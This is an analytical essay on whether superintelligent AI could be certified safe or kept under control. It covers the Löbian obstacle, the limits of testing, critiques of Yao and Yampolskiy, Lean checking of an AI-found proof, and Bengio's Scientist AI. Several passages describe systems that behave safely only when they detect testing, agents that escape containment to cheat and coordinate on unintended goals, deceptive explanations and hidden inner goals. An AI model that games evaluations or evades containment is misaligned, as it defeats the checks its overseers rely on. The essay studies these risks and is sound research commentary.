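Suppose that agent A reasons with a set of axioms and rules called T, and wants to build a more intelligent agent B that also uses T. A can't check all of B's actions in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that any action T proves safe is safe. T cannot prove this guarantee, even though a person who trusts T would accept it. By Löb's theorem, as stated in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), if T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", T also proves X. So if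 T could prove the guarantee for every action, it would prove every action safe, including opening the floodgates above a town.

The theorem follows from the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that no consistent system that includes arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", and add "X is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system can prove that T does not prove X. That amounts to proving its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it must be inconsistent. Since adding "X is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T can prove X.

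In this problem, known as the Löbian obstacle, A could still approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. But that successor could approve only one with even weaker axioms, and eventually the successors could prove very little.

Researchers have found partial ways around this obstacle. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff themselves found two ways to construct an endless series in which reasoning power never falls below a set level. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, showed that certain agents can approve similar successors if their world has a particular causal structure. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. This work concerns idealised agents that reason by proof, whereas today's leading systems learn from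 data.

A certifier can also avoid the obstacle by keeping the checker outside the system. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. If the checker is protected, the system has to prove only that each new version leaves the floodgates shut and cannot alter the checker. It does not have to prove that T is trustworthy. People would decide whether to trust T, as mathematicians already do with their axioms. But the system could then never improve its checker, and someone would still have to write down what must be proved.

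### How much testing would be enough

If nobody can prove a system safe, the certifier has to rely on the system's record. Suppose the system has the same small chance p of failing in each hour, whatever happened before. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ᵖⁿ, which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n hours without a failure, the certifier can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour.

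To show in this way that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, developers would have to test it for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. They can test many copies of a program at once, and a million copies would finish in about four months. But those copies might then run for decades. To be 95% confident that the chance of any failure during the whole deployment is below 1%, developers would need to test the system for about 300 times as many hours as it will be used. For a million copies running for ten years, that means testing 300 million copies for ten years.

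Aircraft engineers avoid this by combining parts that fail independently. If each of two systems fails about once in 32,000 hours, a rate engineers can measure, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Two copies of the same AI would make the same mistakes, so multiplying their failure rates would underestimate how often both fail together.

### Systems that behave differently when tested

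The 3/n rule also assumes that a system behaves in testing as it will in use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers a system that can pick up clues that it is being tested. He proves that if a safe disposition and an unsafe one would produce the same behaviour in every test but different behaviour elsewhere, no result of those tests can tell the two apart, however often the tester repeats them. The proof is short because its assumptions already contain most of the conclusion, and he says he does not intend it as a universal impossibility result.

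He illustrates it with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails are always visible in the tests, but only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava. Another avoids it when there are plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 runs in each setting, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time in the tests and 0.024% in deployment, while the second failed 0.008% of the time in the tests and 48.381% in deployment. A certifier relying on the tests would have expected the second agent to fail about eight times in 100,000 deployment runs, but it failed more than 48,000 times.

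Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to print one label when its instructions said it was being evaluated and another when they said it was deployed. It chose correctly every time on new prompts. When he reworded the instructions, it gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and usually gave no valid label. The experiment shows that a model can be taught to switch, but not that models learn to do so without being taught. A tester who varied the wording would also have noticed that this model behaved oddly, although a more capable system might recognise a test from the meaning of its instructions, however they were worded.

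Another of his results is that the less the clues reveal about whether the system is being tested, the less its behaviour can differ between testing and use. If they reveal nothing, it cannot differ at all. Developers can therefore try to make tests that look exactly like real use. But his formula guarantees a difference of at most one in a billion only if the clues carry less than a billionth of a billionth of a bit of information (one bit is the result of a single coin flip). Nobody could measure so little information. Some clues also cannot be removed, because nobody would test a system by giving it control of a real dam.

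This argument matters even to a certifier who tolerates rare failures, because it casts doubt on whether anyone could know that failures are rare. But it applies only to evidence from behaviour. Evidence about a system's internal workings might distinguish the two dispositions, though Santos-Grueiro notes that connecting particular internal features to reliably good behaviour is still an open problem.

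### A worked audit

Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible, and supports this with theorems from five fields. Yao assumes that capable systems can compute a very wide range of functions, that safety means no catastrophe on any input, that more error never means less risk, and that the error society will tolerate shrinks towards zero as systems become more capable. Much of the conclusion depends on the demand for zero error.

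To show that the tolerated error goes to zero, Yao lets both a system's capability and the damage it could do grow to infinity. But no real system is infinitely capable, and the damage can't exceed the loss of everything that people value. If there is a worst possible outcome, the tolerated error stops at some tiny number above zero.

Yao's central paradox also holds only if a safe system must make no errors. Yao argues that developers use machine learning because they can't write down every rule, yet teaching a system to be safe would take a complete set of examples, which requires knowing every rule. Developers have trained programs to read handwriting with some mistakes, though the same reasoning implies they couldn't, because nobody can list every way of writing each letter.

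Yao tries to extend the results to small errors. One theorem says that checking a system is coNP-complete, which means that every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case. The proof uses a system with m bits of input that may be unsafe on only one of its 2ᵐ possible inputs, so it works only if the tolerated error rate is below 1 in 2ᵐ. Yao proposes tolerating one error in a billion. At that level the proof covers systems with at most 29 bits of input, and a computer that checked a billion inputs a second could check every possible input in about half a second. A system that made 1,000 decisions a second would need a much stricter limit to fail only once in a billion hours. The proof would then cover systems with up to 51 bits of input, which the same computer could check in 26 days.

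Another theorem is that safe policies have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume among all possible policies, as a single point takes up no length on a line. Yao argues that a small change to a safe network's settings can always make it unsafe. But Yao also says that the safety margin varies continuously with the settings. If a network's margin is twice what it needs to be, every sufficiently small change leaves it safe, so the safe networks around it fill some volume. In Yao's own simulation, about 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold, whereas a set of measure zero should have produced none. Even measure zero wouldn't make safe policies impossible to find. Whole numbers have measure zero among all numbers, and people find them easily by looking for them deliberately.

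A separate theorem is meant to extend the results about zero error to small errors, but its proof wrongly treats the policies that meet a looser limit as a subset of those that meet a stricter one. The looser limit can allow more policies, just as the point at zero on a ruler has no length but the points within a millimetre of it do.

Two further results assume what they are supposed to show. In one, Yao proves that training will almost never reach a safe policy, but takes as an axiom that the safe policies form an extremely thin set. In the other, Yao calculates that safe policies are vanishingly rare by assuming that exactly one possible function is safe. If only one input were dangerous and each answer were a yes or a no, half of all functions would be safe. Yao only briefly sketches the arguments that safety rules are too long for any network to store and that training for capability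 works against safety.

Yao's claims about testing hold up better. To see one disaster of a kind that happens once in a million cases, developers need to test about a million cases, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule. A system can also pass any finite set of tests and still fail on an input that nobody tried. Yao is also right that average results are a poor guide when a capable system may be searching for the exceptions. These points give a certifier good reason to reject an application that relies on test results alone. They don't rule out systems that are safe by construction. Yao writes that the results are "not a declaration of impossibility" and lists such systems among the remaining options.

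## Testing the argument that the less intelligent cannot control the more intelligent

Theorems probably persuade fewer people than the much simpler idea that nobody could control something far more intelligent than themselves. Von Wendt and Ellen, summarising Yampolskiy, write that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones, because "no such design is possible". A claim about every possible design needs an argument that covers them all, and most of the informal arguments cover much less.

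### An order that nobody can obey

The shortest of them is Yampolskiy's paradox about the order "Disobey!", which neither an AI nor a soldier can obey without disobeying. If a fully controlled AI must carry out every order, nobody can fully control an AI.

The conclusion follows, but only because "fully controlled" includes orders that make no sense. Yampolskiy distinguishes "Disobey!" from an impossible order such as "draw a four-sided triangle", because only "Disobey!" is an order that the AI breaks by following it. The difference hardly matters to an operator, since in both cases the AI can reply that it cannot carry out the order and wait for a better one, and she loses nothing she wanted. She would lose something if the AI ignored an order it could carry out, such as "stop", but the paradox gives no reason to expect that. A certifier who wants people to be able to shut a system down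 needs it to obey just the order to stop, which isn't paradoxical.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Yampolskiy's argument from unpredictability is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
3. But a superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person.
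4. So nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The second step is doubtful. If a program always gives the same answer to the same input, a person can predict its decision by running a copy first, which doesn't take great intelligence. She may not know whether the decision is good or what input the system will receive in the world, but those are different problems from being unable to predict its decision.

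Even if the argument works, it shows only that some decisions will surprise us. A beginner playing a top chess engine cannot predict most of its moves, but she can be nearly certain that she will lose. She can also be certain that its bishops will stay on their own colours, because the software blocks illegal moves. Yampolskiy allows for such predictions, since he says unpredictability does not rule out statistical forecasts that beat chance.

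The beginner's two predictions rest on different knowledge. She expects to lose because she knows the engine's goal, which its programmers wrote. Developers train today's language models instead of writing their goals, and a model could learn a goal that differs from the intended one only in situations that never came up in training. Her prediction about the bishops depends on a limit that holds however clever the engine is, but a system that found a bug in the software might get around it. Control without prediction therefore requires people either to know a system's goals or to build limits that it cannot break. Both are hard, but Yampolskiy's proof doesn't show that either is impossible.

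### Understanding a system well enough

A related argument is that a human brain has a finite number of possible states and some possible minds have more, so no human could fully understand those minds. Yampolskiy concludes that for some decisions of a superintelligence, no explanation could be both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. To show that superintelligence is uncontrollable, the argument also needs the premise that people can't control what they don't fully understand.

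That extra premise is false as a general rule. No engineer can keep in mind everything in a data centre's memory, yet engineers run data centres. Doctors still do not fully understand how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness, but they have used them since the 1840s and know which doses work and what to watch for.

Unlike an anaesthetic, an AI system might try to deceive the people overseeing it. An explanation simple enough for people to follow has to leave something out, and a deceptive system would choose what to leave out. A partial explanation is enough only if someone can check that the missing part doesn't matter.

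Yampolskiy also appeals to control theory, the mathematical study of how to regulate machines and other changing systems. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that a regulator which is both as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. He argues that people cannot model a superintelligence and therefore cannot regulate one. But the theorem describes the best possible regulator, and worse ones are often good enough. A thermostat can keep a room at about 20 °C without a model of the furniture or of the people who open the door.

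A passage from Ashby that Yampolskiy quotes is more worrying. A thermostat responds to a draught only once the room gets colder, which is the error it is supposed to prevent. If it prevented every error, it would have no information to act on. So any regulator that works by correcting errors must let some happen. This is fine for a room, because the first error is a fraction of a degree. People have learned to control most technologies in the same way, by correcting small failures before they grew. They could do the same with superintelligence only if they could notice and survive its early failures.

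### Autonomy and control

Yampolskiy's broadest argument is that as a system becomes more capable, it also becomes more autonomous, which leaves people with less control over it and makes it less safe. He concludes that people lose both control and safety beyond some level of capability.

He illustrates this with two curves, one rising and one falling, but they are sketched rather than plotted from measurements. He also equates more autonomy with less safety, but autonomy can make a machine safer. Some fighter jets pull up by themselves if they are about to hit the ground, which has saved pilots who had blacked out.

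Yampolskiy then concedes that people could give up some capability in return for some control, and that the result could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. In Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a short version of his case, he calls this equilibrium between capability and control "our best chance to protect our species". A certifier who tolerates some risk would want to know whether such a system could still be superintelligent. If so, the trade-off would not rule out meeting the consensus condition; otherwise, people could have useful AI but the ban would stay. We can't tell from the diagram, because it doesn't mark where human ability lies.

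He also argues against letting a superintelligence act as a wise adviser. He says its values would have to be better than ours, and therefore different, because an adviser with the same values would be of little use. But a doctor can share her patient's goal of recovery and still be useful because she knows more medicine. His objection is stronger against an adviser that acts on what people would want after much more thought, because people today might hate the result. That is a good reason to require the system to ask first and to stop when people say no.

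### Babies, tigers and Meta's head of AI

Geoffrey Hinton has often made the simpler argument in interviews that he knows of very few cases in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. His usual example of such a case is a baby controlling its mother. Yampolskiy uses the same example to make the opposite point, that babies are looked after but are not in control. Both descriptions are fair. A crying baby can get her parents out of bed at night, but she can't decide where the family lives. She has this influence because her parents care about her.

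Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a similar argument on 22 November 2026. He wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Nobody has a scale that gives "1000x smarter" a definite meaning, and "hard to imagine" is the weaker kind of impossibility, where nobody can see a way yet. Wang added that he strongly believed people could build technology that gives humans more agency if the industry changed course, so he was warning about the present path rather than claiming that every path fails.

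The argument is most defensible in this form:

1. If one being is far more intelligent than another, the less intelligent one can control it only if the more intelligent one goes along with it.
2. A superintelligence would be far more intelligent than people.
3. So people could control a superintelligence only if it went along with being controlled.

The evidence for the first premise comes mainly from animals. People control tigers because they are smarter, not stronger. It is reasonable to expect that people could not control an unwilling superintelligence for the same reason, so a certifier should be very sceptical of any plan that depends on holding one against its will.

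Yampolskiy quotes two AI researchers, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who accept that control may be nearly impossible if the gap in intelligence is large and the system is trying to escape. They reply that people have one key advantage, since they choose the system's goals. No animal designed humans or chose their goals, so the history of humans and animals is little evidence of how much this advantage would help. The reply depends on people being able to give a system the goals they intended, which they can't currently do reliably. If they got the goals wrong and noticed only after the gap had become large, the first premise would apply in full.

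### Checking an answer that you could not have found

An overseer often does not need to be about as capable as whatever it oversees, though the gap argument also tends to rely on the assumption that it does. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that finding the two factors had taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone can check the multiplication by hand in a few minutes.

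Two days before Wang's post, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a much larger example, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) presents the post as a response to this proof. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about a function whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI model Claude, which he said often "outpaced" him. It consisted of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and was too long for anyone to read in full.

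The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they did:

- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it. Experts had already vetted that statement.
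- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.
- The checkers ran on an inert copy, so that malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

These are sensible precautions against an author nobody trusts. They follow four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post published nine days earlier on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The post warned that AI-written Lean code needs such tests before anyone relies on it, and mentioned that Lean itself had contained a bug that threatened its soundness.

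Later checks have given the same result. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six checkers accepted a rewritten version of only 76,000 lines on 26 November, after a run of about five hours. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that nobody had documented a serious error by 1 December.

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes as "formalistic, hyper-literal and remorseless". The kernel has almost none of Claude's abilities and could never have found the proof, but Claude could not have got a false proof past it unless the kernel had a bug. So some overseers can be effective even when they are much less capable than the system they oversee.

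People trust the proof much more than they understand it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize, and that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understands the argument. Rubinstein's 265-page guide still depends on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove outright. On 2 December the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz published a six-page account of the central idea, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). A certifier who only needs to know that a claim is true could rely on the kernel, but that would not be enough for one who reads "controllably" as requiring people to understand and direct a system's decisions.

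### Questions without a checker

Defenders of the gap argument can reasonably answer that most important questions are not like the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had agreed on exactly what it says, the file contained everything needed to settle it, and checking the file changed nothing in the world.

Suppose instead that a superintelligence recommends a tax reform and promises that it will make people better off in 20 years. People disagree about what "better off" means, and the only complete test is to carry out the reform and wait 20 years. Whether a superintelligence is safe is much more like the question about taxes than the one about primes.

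The methods behind the proof may also make AI harder to control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that these methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. If Yudkowsky is right, AI will improve fastest at tasks with results that can be reliably checked. These include building more capable systems, but may not include judging whether those systems are safe. AI would then move further ahead of people while they still had to judge its safety largely without reliable tests.

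Many questions fall in between. Doctors who could never have invented a drug can give it to half the patients in a trial and find out whether it lowers blood pressure. But a trial of a few thousand people can easily miss a rare harm, or one that takes 30 years to appear. People could also accept only those answers from a superintelligence that come with a proof or a quick test. They would lose a lot of what they wanted it for. It is unclear how much, and the case for building such a system at all could depend on that.

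### What today's failures can show

Experiments have generally found that weaker overseers can supervise stronger systems on some tasks, but that supervision gets harder as the gap in capability widens. In 2026, AI agents at leading laboratories got out of their developers' test environments.

Both are good reasons to distrust present methods, but the uncontrollability claim covers every method anyone will ever invent. If an agent escapes through a fault that engineers can find and repair, its escape shows that this environment was badly built, not that every environment must have such a fault. Failures would be better evidence if they continued for decades despite serious effort and many different approaches, as they did with perpetual motion. Present failures already matter to a certifier, because the question under the Statement is whether developers *will* build superintelligence safely,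 and a laboratory's record is evidence about that.

Yampolskiy draws a stronger lesson from past failures, proposing as a general law that every security system eventually fails: "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." No record of success could count against this claim. Probability alone also does not make failure certain. If a system has a 1% chance of failing every year, it will almost certainly fail in the end. But if the chance is 1% in the first year and halves each year after that, the chance that it ever fails is below 2%. Permanent control therefore requires the risk to keep falling, which is difficult but logically possible.

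### Machines that maintain themselves

The independent researcher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who co-wrote the summary of Yampolskiy's paper, make an argument that would apply even if a superintelligence had no wish to harm anyone. It concerns machines that can run, repair and replace themselves without people:

1. Such machines have to keep producing new parts and new programs.
2. The parts and programs vary. Those whose effects happen to help produce more of the same kind become more common, whatever anyone intended.
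3. Hardware and human bodies need different conditions.
4. No control system can detect and correct all the effects that the machines have on their surroundings.
5. So the machines gradually change the planet until people can no longer live on it.

To illustrate the third premise, Ellen points out that making chips involves heating silicon dioxide to more than 1,400 °C, while finished chips run best when very cold. People need something close to room temperature. Landry estimates that the process would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years.

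The weakest step is from the fourth premise to the conclusion. A control system may miss countless effects and still keep the air breathable. Chip factories, for example, already contain furnaces that would kill anyone inside them, but the furnaces don't make the surrounding towns hotter. Ellen accepts that the question is whether the amount of control possible exceeds the amount people need, but he argues informally and doesn't calculate either amount.

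The second premise is also open to doubt. Natural selection works on differences that pass from one generation to the next, and computers can copy programs far more faithfully than living things copy genes. A factory could compare a 256-bit fingerprint of each copy with that of a master version, and a random copying error would escape this check about once in 10⁷⁷ times. Landry and Ellen would reply that learning machines change their programs all the time, not just by accident, and that error correction removes only the harmful changes it can detect, leaving the others to spread. This is a serious worry if machines are allowed to change themselves in any way, but a smaller one if they are allowed to make only changes that a protected checker has approved. Such a checker would have to cover effects on the environment as well as the program's own behaviour.

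Another common reply is that a well-designed superintelligence would foresee the danger and prevent it, if necessary by shutting itself down. Ellen answers that people who say this are assuming the control he argues is impossible. He is right that nobody can assume it. But changes large enough to make the Earth uninhabitable would be detectable with thermometers and air samples long before they killed everyone. It is less certain that anyone would act in time. People have measured rising carbon dioxide for decades but have been slow to stop it because doing so is expensive.

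The argument doesn't apply to a superintelligence that still depends on people to make its chips and run its power stations, and the Statement's definition includes such systems. A certifier could therefore make human-run factories a condition of approval. That condition would be hard to enforce by reviewing one system at a time, because companies could automate mines, chip plants and power stations separately, each for ordinary commercial reasons, until the machines together could run without people.

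## Deciding whether the arguments reach narrow, tool or non-agentic systems

Most arguments that superintelligence cannot be controlled are about agents, systems that have goals and act in the world to achieve them. Many AI systems are not agents, and some researchers think a superintelligence need not be one either. If they are right, the ban could still lift for non-agentic superintelligence even if superintelligent agents cannot be controlled.

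### Three properties that come apart

People who propose safer kinds of AI often use "narrow", "tool" and "non-agentic" as if they meant the same thing. A narrow system has abilities in only one domain. A tool does something only when a person asks it to. A non-agentic system answers or predicts but does not pursue goals by acting in the world.

A program that trades shares by itself is narrow, but it is an agent, not a tool. A program that publishes a weather forecast every hour is narrow and non-agentic, but it isn't a tool, because nobody asks for each forecast. An assistant that waits for an order and then spends a week online carrying it out is both a tool and an agent.

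Being a tool protects people least, because they can quickly change how they use a system. Being narrow protects them more, but it doesn't help meet the consensus condition. The Statement's ban doesn't cover narrow systems, so building one requires no consensus, though a law might draw the line elsewhere. The Statement's definition of superintelligence doesn't mention goals, so a system that only answered questions could count as a superintelligence if it answered all of them better than any expert, and this kind of system matters most for the ban.

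### What each argument needs

The undecidability argument applies only to systems whose effects can depend on the result of any calculation at all. It doesn't cover a chess engine, which can only output legal moves. Gumbau Mezquita points out that chess has about 10⁴⁴ positions, far too many for any monitor to work through. People therefore can't check by exhaustive search that an engine always plays the best move, but they can still prove that it only plays chess.

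Pérez-Acle's proofs apply even to an assistant without goals if it writes programs. They concern the programs it submits, which can express any calculation, so its reasons for writing them make no difference. A conservative checker is still the remedy, and it should work better here because an assistant without goals does not look for the checker's mistakes.

The argument from the gap in intelligence assumes a system that has its own aims and would resist control. Its evidence comes from tigers and people, which all have aims, but a system without aims has no reason to resist. A calculator, for example, is far better than people at arithmetic and is still easy to control. Part of the argument still applies to systems without aims, because people who can't check a system's answers might come to follow them anyway, and so give up control voluntarily.

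Arguments from self-modification apply only to systems that change. Developers can freeze a trained system and treat every retrained version as a new system that needs its own approval. The frozen system would then fall under Gumbau Mezquita's exemption for systems that have stopped changing. Whether a system changes has little to do with whether it is an agent, since developers can freeze an agent too, and a question-answering system could keep learning every night.

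The argument from the limits of testing is the hardest to rule out for narrow, tool or non-agentic systems, because a system doesn't need a goal to behave differently in tests and in use. But if it has no goals, its errors are less likely to work together toward an outcome.

### Four systems compared

A protein-structure predictor, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, takes a protein's sequence of amino acids and outputs a position in space for each atom. Someone could use those positions to design a poison, but the danger would come from that person rather than from the output.

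A theorem prover's goal is to find proofs, which lies entirely within mathematics. Its output can be more dangerous than a list of positions, because a file of Lean code can contain instructions that a computer carries out while reading it. The people who checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis used an inert copy for this reason.

A general question-answerer can output any text, including programs and plans. An autonomous research agent also runs the programs and carries out the plans. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the UK government research funder ARIA, describes systems that form hypotheses, design and run experiments, process the results and start again. Bengio writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that in recent incidents agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified.

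| System | Narrow, tool or non-agentic? | Does undecidability apply? | Does the gap in intelligence apply? | Does self-modification apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | All three | No, because it outputs only positions | No, because it has no aims | Not if its developers freeze it |
| Theorem prover | Narrow and a tool, with a goal inside mathematics | Only if someone runs code from its proofs without checking it | Very little, because its goal concerns only proofs | Not if its developers freeze it |
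| General question-answerer | A tool and non-agentic, but not narrow | Yes, through the programs it writes | Only if training has given it hidden aims, or if people follow answers they can't check | Not if its developers freeze it, though it could help them write a successor |
| Autonomous research agent | None of the three | Yes | Yes, once it is far more intelligent than people | Yes, if it can change its own code or train a successor |

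The general question-answerer is the only one of the four for which it is unclear whether the arguments apply. That depends mostly on whether training can produce such a system without hidden aims.

### How Scientist AI is meant to work

Yoshua Bengio, one of the Statement's signatories, leads the most developed attempt to design one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call their design Scientist AI, because it is supposed to explain the world as an ideal scientist would, without trying to change it. (The "AI Scientists" that ARIA describes are agents, so the similar names are misleading.)

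The first part is a model of the world, which produces theories that could explain the data and gives each one a probability. The second part is an inference machine, which answers a question by working out what each theory implies and averaging the results, weighted by each theory's probability.

Suppose someone asks whether a new solvent will poison a river. One theory has a probability of 90% and implies a 0.1% chance of poisoning. Another has a probability of 10% and implies a 50% chance. Weighting the two theories by their probabilities gives a chance of about 5%. A system that relied only on the more probable theory would give 0.1% and miss most of the risk.

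This caution matters when people use Scientist AI as a guardrail for an agent. Before the agent acts, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause a specified harm, and a simple program blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a limit people have set. With a limit of 1%, an agent could not release the solvent. Bengio and colleagues also want scientists to use the system directly and AI researchers to use it to help build a safer superintelligence.

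In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) sort the data before training, separating facts from claims that people have made. Most text shows only that somebody said something. If a forum user wrote in 2009 that vaccines cause autism, the dataset records that the user wrote this, not that vaccines cause autism. The system then has to estimate how likely the claim is to be true, treating its truth as one possible explanation of why the user made it. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations enter the data as facts. People can then ask the system what is true, and not just what a person would say. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compares such a system to the laws of physics, which yield predictions without favouring any outcome.

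Bengio and colleagues think that today's language models pick up hidden goals in two ways. The models learn to imitate human writing, which is full of human goals, and then developers reward them for answers that people like. Scientist AI avoids the first because it learns to explain human writing rather than imitate it. It avoids the second because nothing that happens after it gives an answer affects its training, a property the researchers call consequence invariance. The data are fixed in advance, and developers choose between versions only by how well they fit those data.

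The training problem also has a single best solution, which is the probabilities that follow from the data and the starting assumptions. More computing power should bring the system closer to this solution, and a system that reached it could not have preferences about the future. The system also keeps no memory between questions, so it would struggle to carry out a long plan.

### What LawZero has shown so far

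Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 Bengio was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals.

LawZero's main published result is the safety theorem in the 2026 paper. No real training run reaches the perfect solution, so the theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous imperfect predictor. "Dangerous" here means that releasing its answers, even behind the guardrail, raises the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with releasing nothing. Group all possible predictors by how inaccurate they are. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let C be the most by which training can multiply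 that fraction. Then, at every stage of training:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous, and training makes a dangerous one at most a thousand times more likely, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

The proof is short because the inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of C and R. Knowing whether C and R are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice. They expect R to be small because serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users before those users suffered severe harm. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

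Bengio and colleagues say that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. But without independence the chance could be far higher, because a predictor that misunderstood what psychological harm is could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. They accept that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, and argue that it should be rare.

Where training starts also matters. They argue that a predictor with random initial settings would almost never be able to carry out a complex harmful plan. But TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, published at LawZero's launch, reports that LawZero would use open-source AI models for training. If it starts from a language model that has already learned to imitate people, R could be much larger than with random settings.

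No one has yet tested the theorem experimentally. The paper reports no experiments, and it sets requirements for the program that sorts the data but does not provide a finished algorithm. LawZero's public summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", and says the paper proposes experiments to check those assumptions. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale. In November, Be Giant still described the system as being built by researchers. A certifier would therefore be judging a design and a conditional proof without test results.

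Bengio told reporters at the launch that a guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. A guardrail for a superintelligent agent would then probably be a superintelligence too, so the ban would cover it. LawZero therefore could not use Scientist AI to make superintelligent agents acceptable until Scientist AI itself had met the consensus condition.

### Many services instead of one system

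Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, separates ability from goals differently. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* argues that AI could come to do everything people can do without any single system that does it all, an arrangement he calls comprehensive AI services. One service might translate, another design bridges, a third check the designs, and others develop new services. Each would do a limited task with limited time and resources. Some might be agents, but only for the length of the task. Bengio and colleagues mention similar limits for making agents safer, such as restricting an agent's knowledge to one field or limiting what actions it can take or how far ahead it can plan.

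A certifier could examine most of these services one at a time, and many would be too narrow for the impossibility arguments to matter. The collection is harder to judge, because all the services together might outperform people at everything even though no single one would, and it is unclear whether the Statement's definition covers a collection. Services that are safe separately can also become dangerous when combined. For example, a service that works out what each voter fears and another that writes persuasive letters might both pass inspection, and then someone could connect them just before an election. The 2026 paper on Scientist AI also leaves open whether several predictors that interact would still be safe.

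### Whether goals could emerge anyway

A good predictor has to forecast what people and AI agents will do, so it has to work out how they plan. Some researchers worry that such a planning process could come to control the predictor's own answers. They call a goal-seeking process that arises inside a trained system an inner optimiser.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can model planning without using it to choose its answers, just as a detective can predict a murderer's next move without wanting to kill anyone. They add that an inner optimiser could cause serious harm only by distorting many safety estimates, and that training would penalise the resulting loss of accuracy.

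This is a good reply if the distortions are frequent, but if the predictor is wrong on only a few crucial questions out of billions, its average accuracy will hardly fall. The design partly addresses this by reserving a share of the training for questions about safety and by requiring the predictor to support its harder answers with written statements that people can inspect. Bengio and colleagues concede that beliefs the system cannot put into words might stay hidden. So the design gives good reasons to expect fewer hidden goals than in today's models, but a certifier would still need evidence that a particular trained system has none.

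### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even a predictor with no goals can affect events, because people act on its answers. If it forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If a forecast that the bank will survive would also come true once published, either forecast would be accurate. Something other than accuracy then has to determine which one is published, and that choice determines whether the bank fails.

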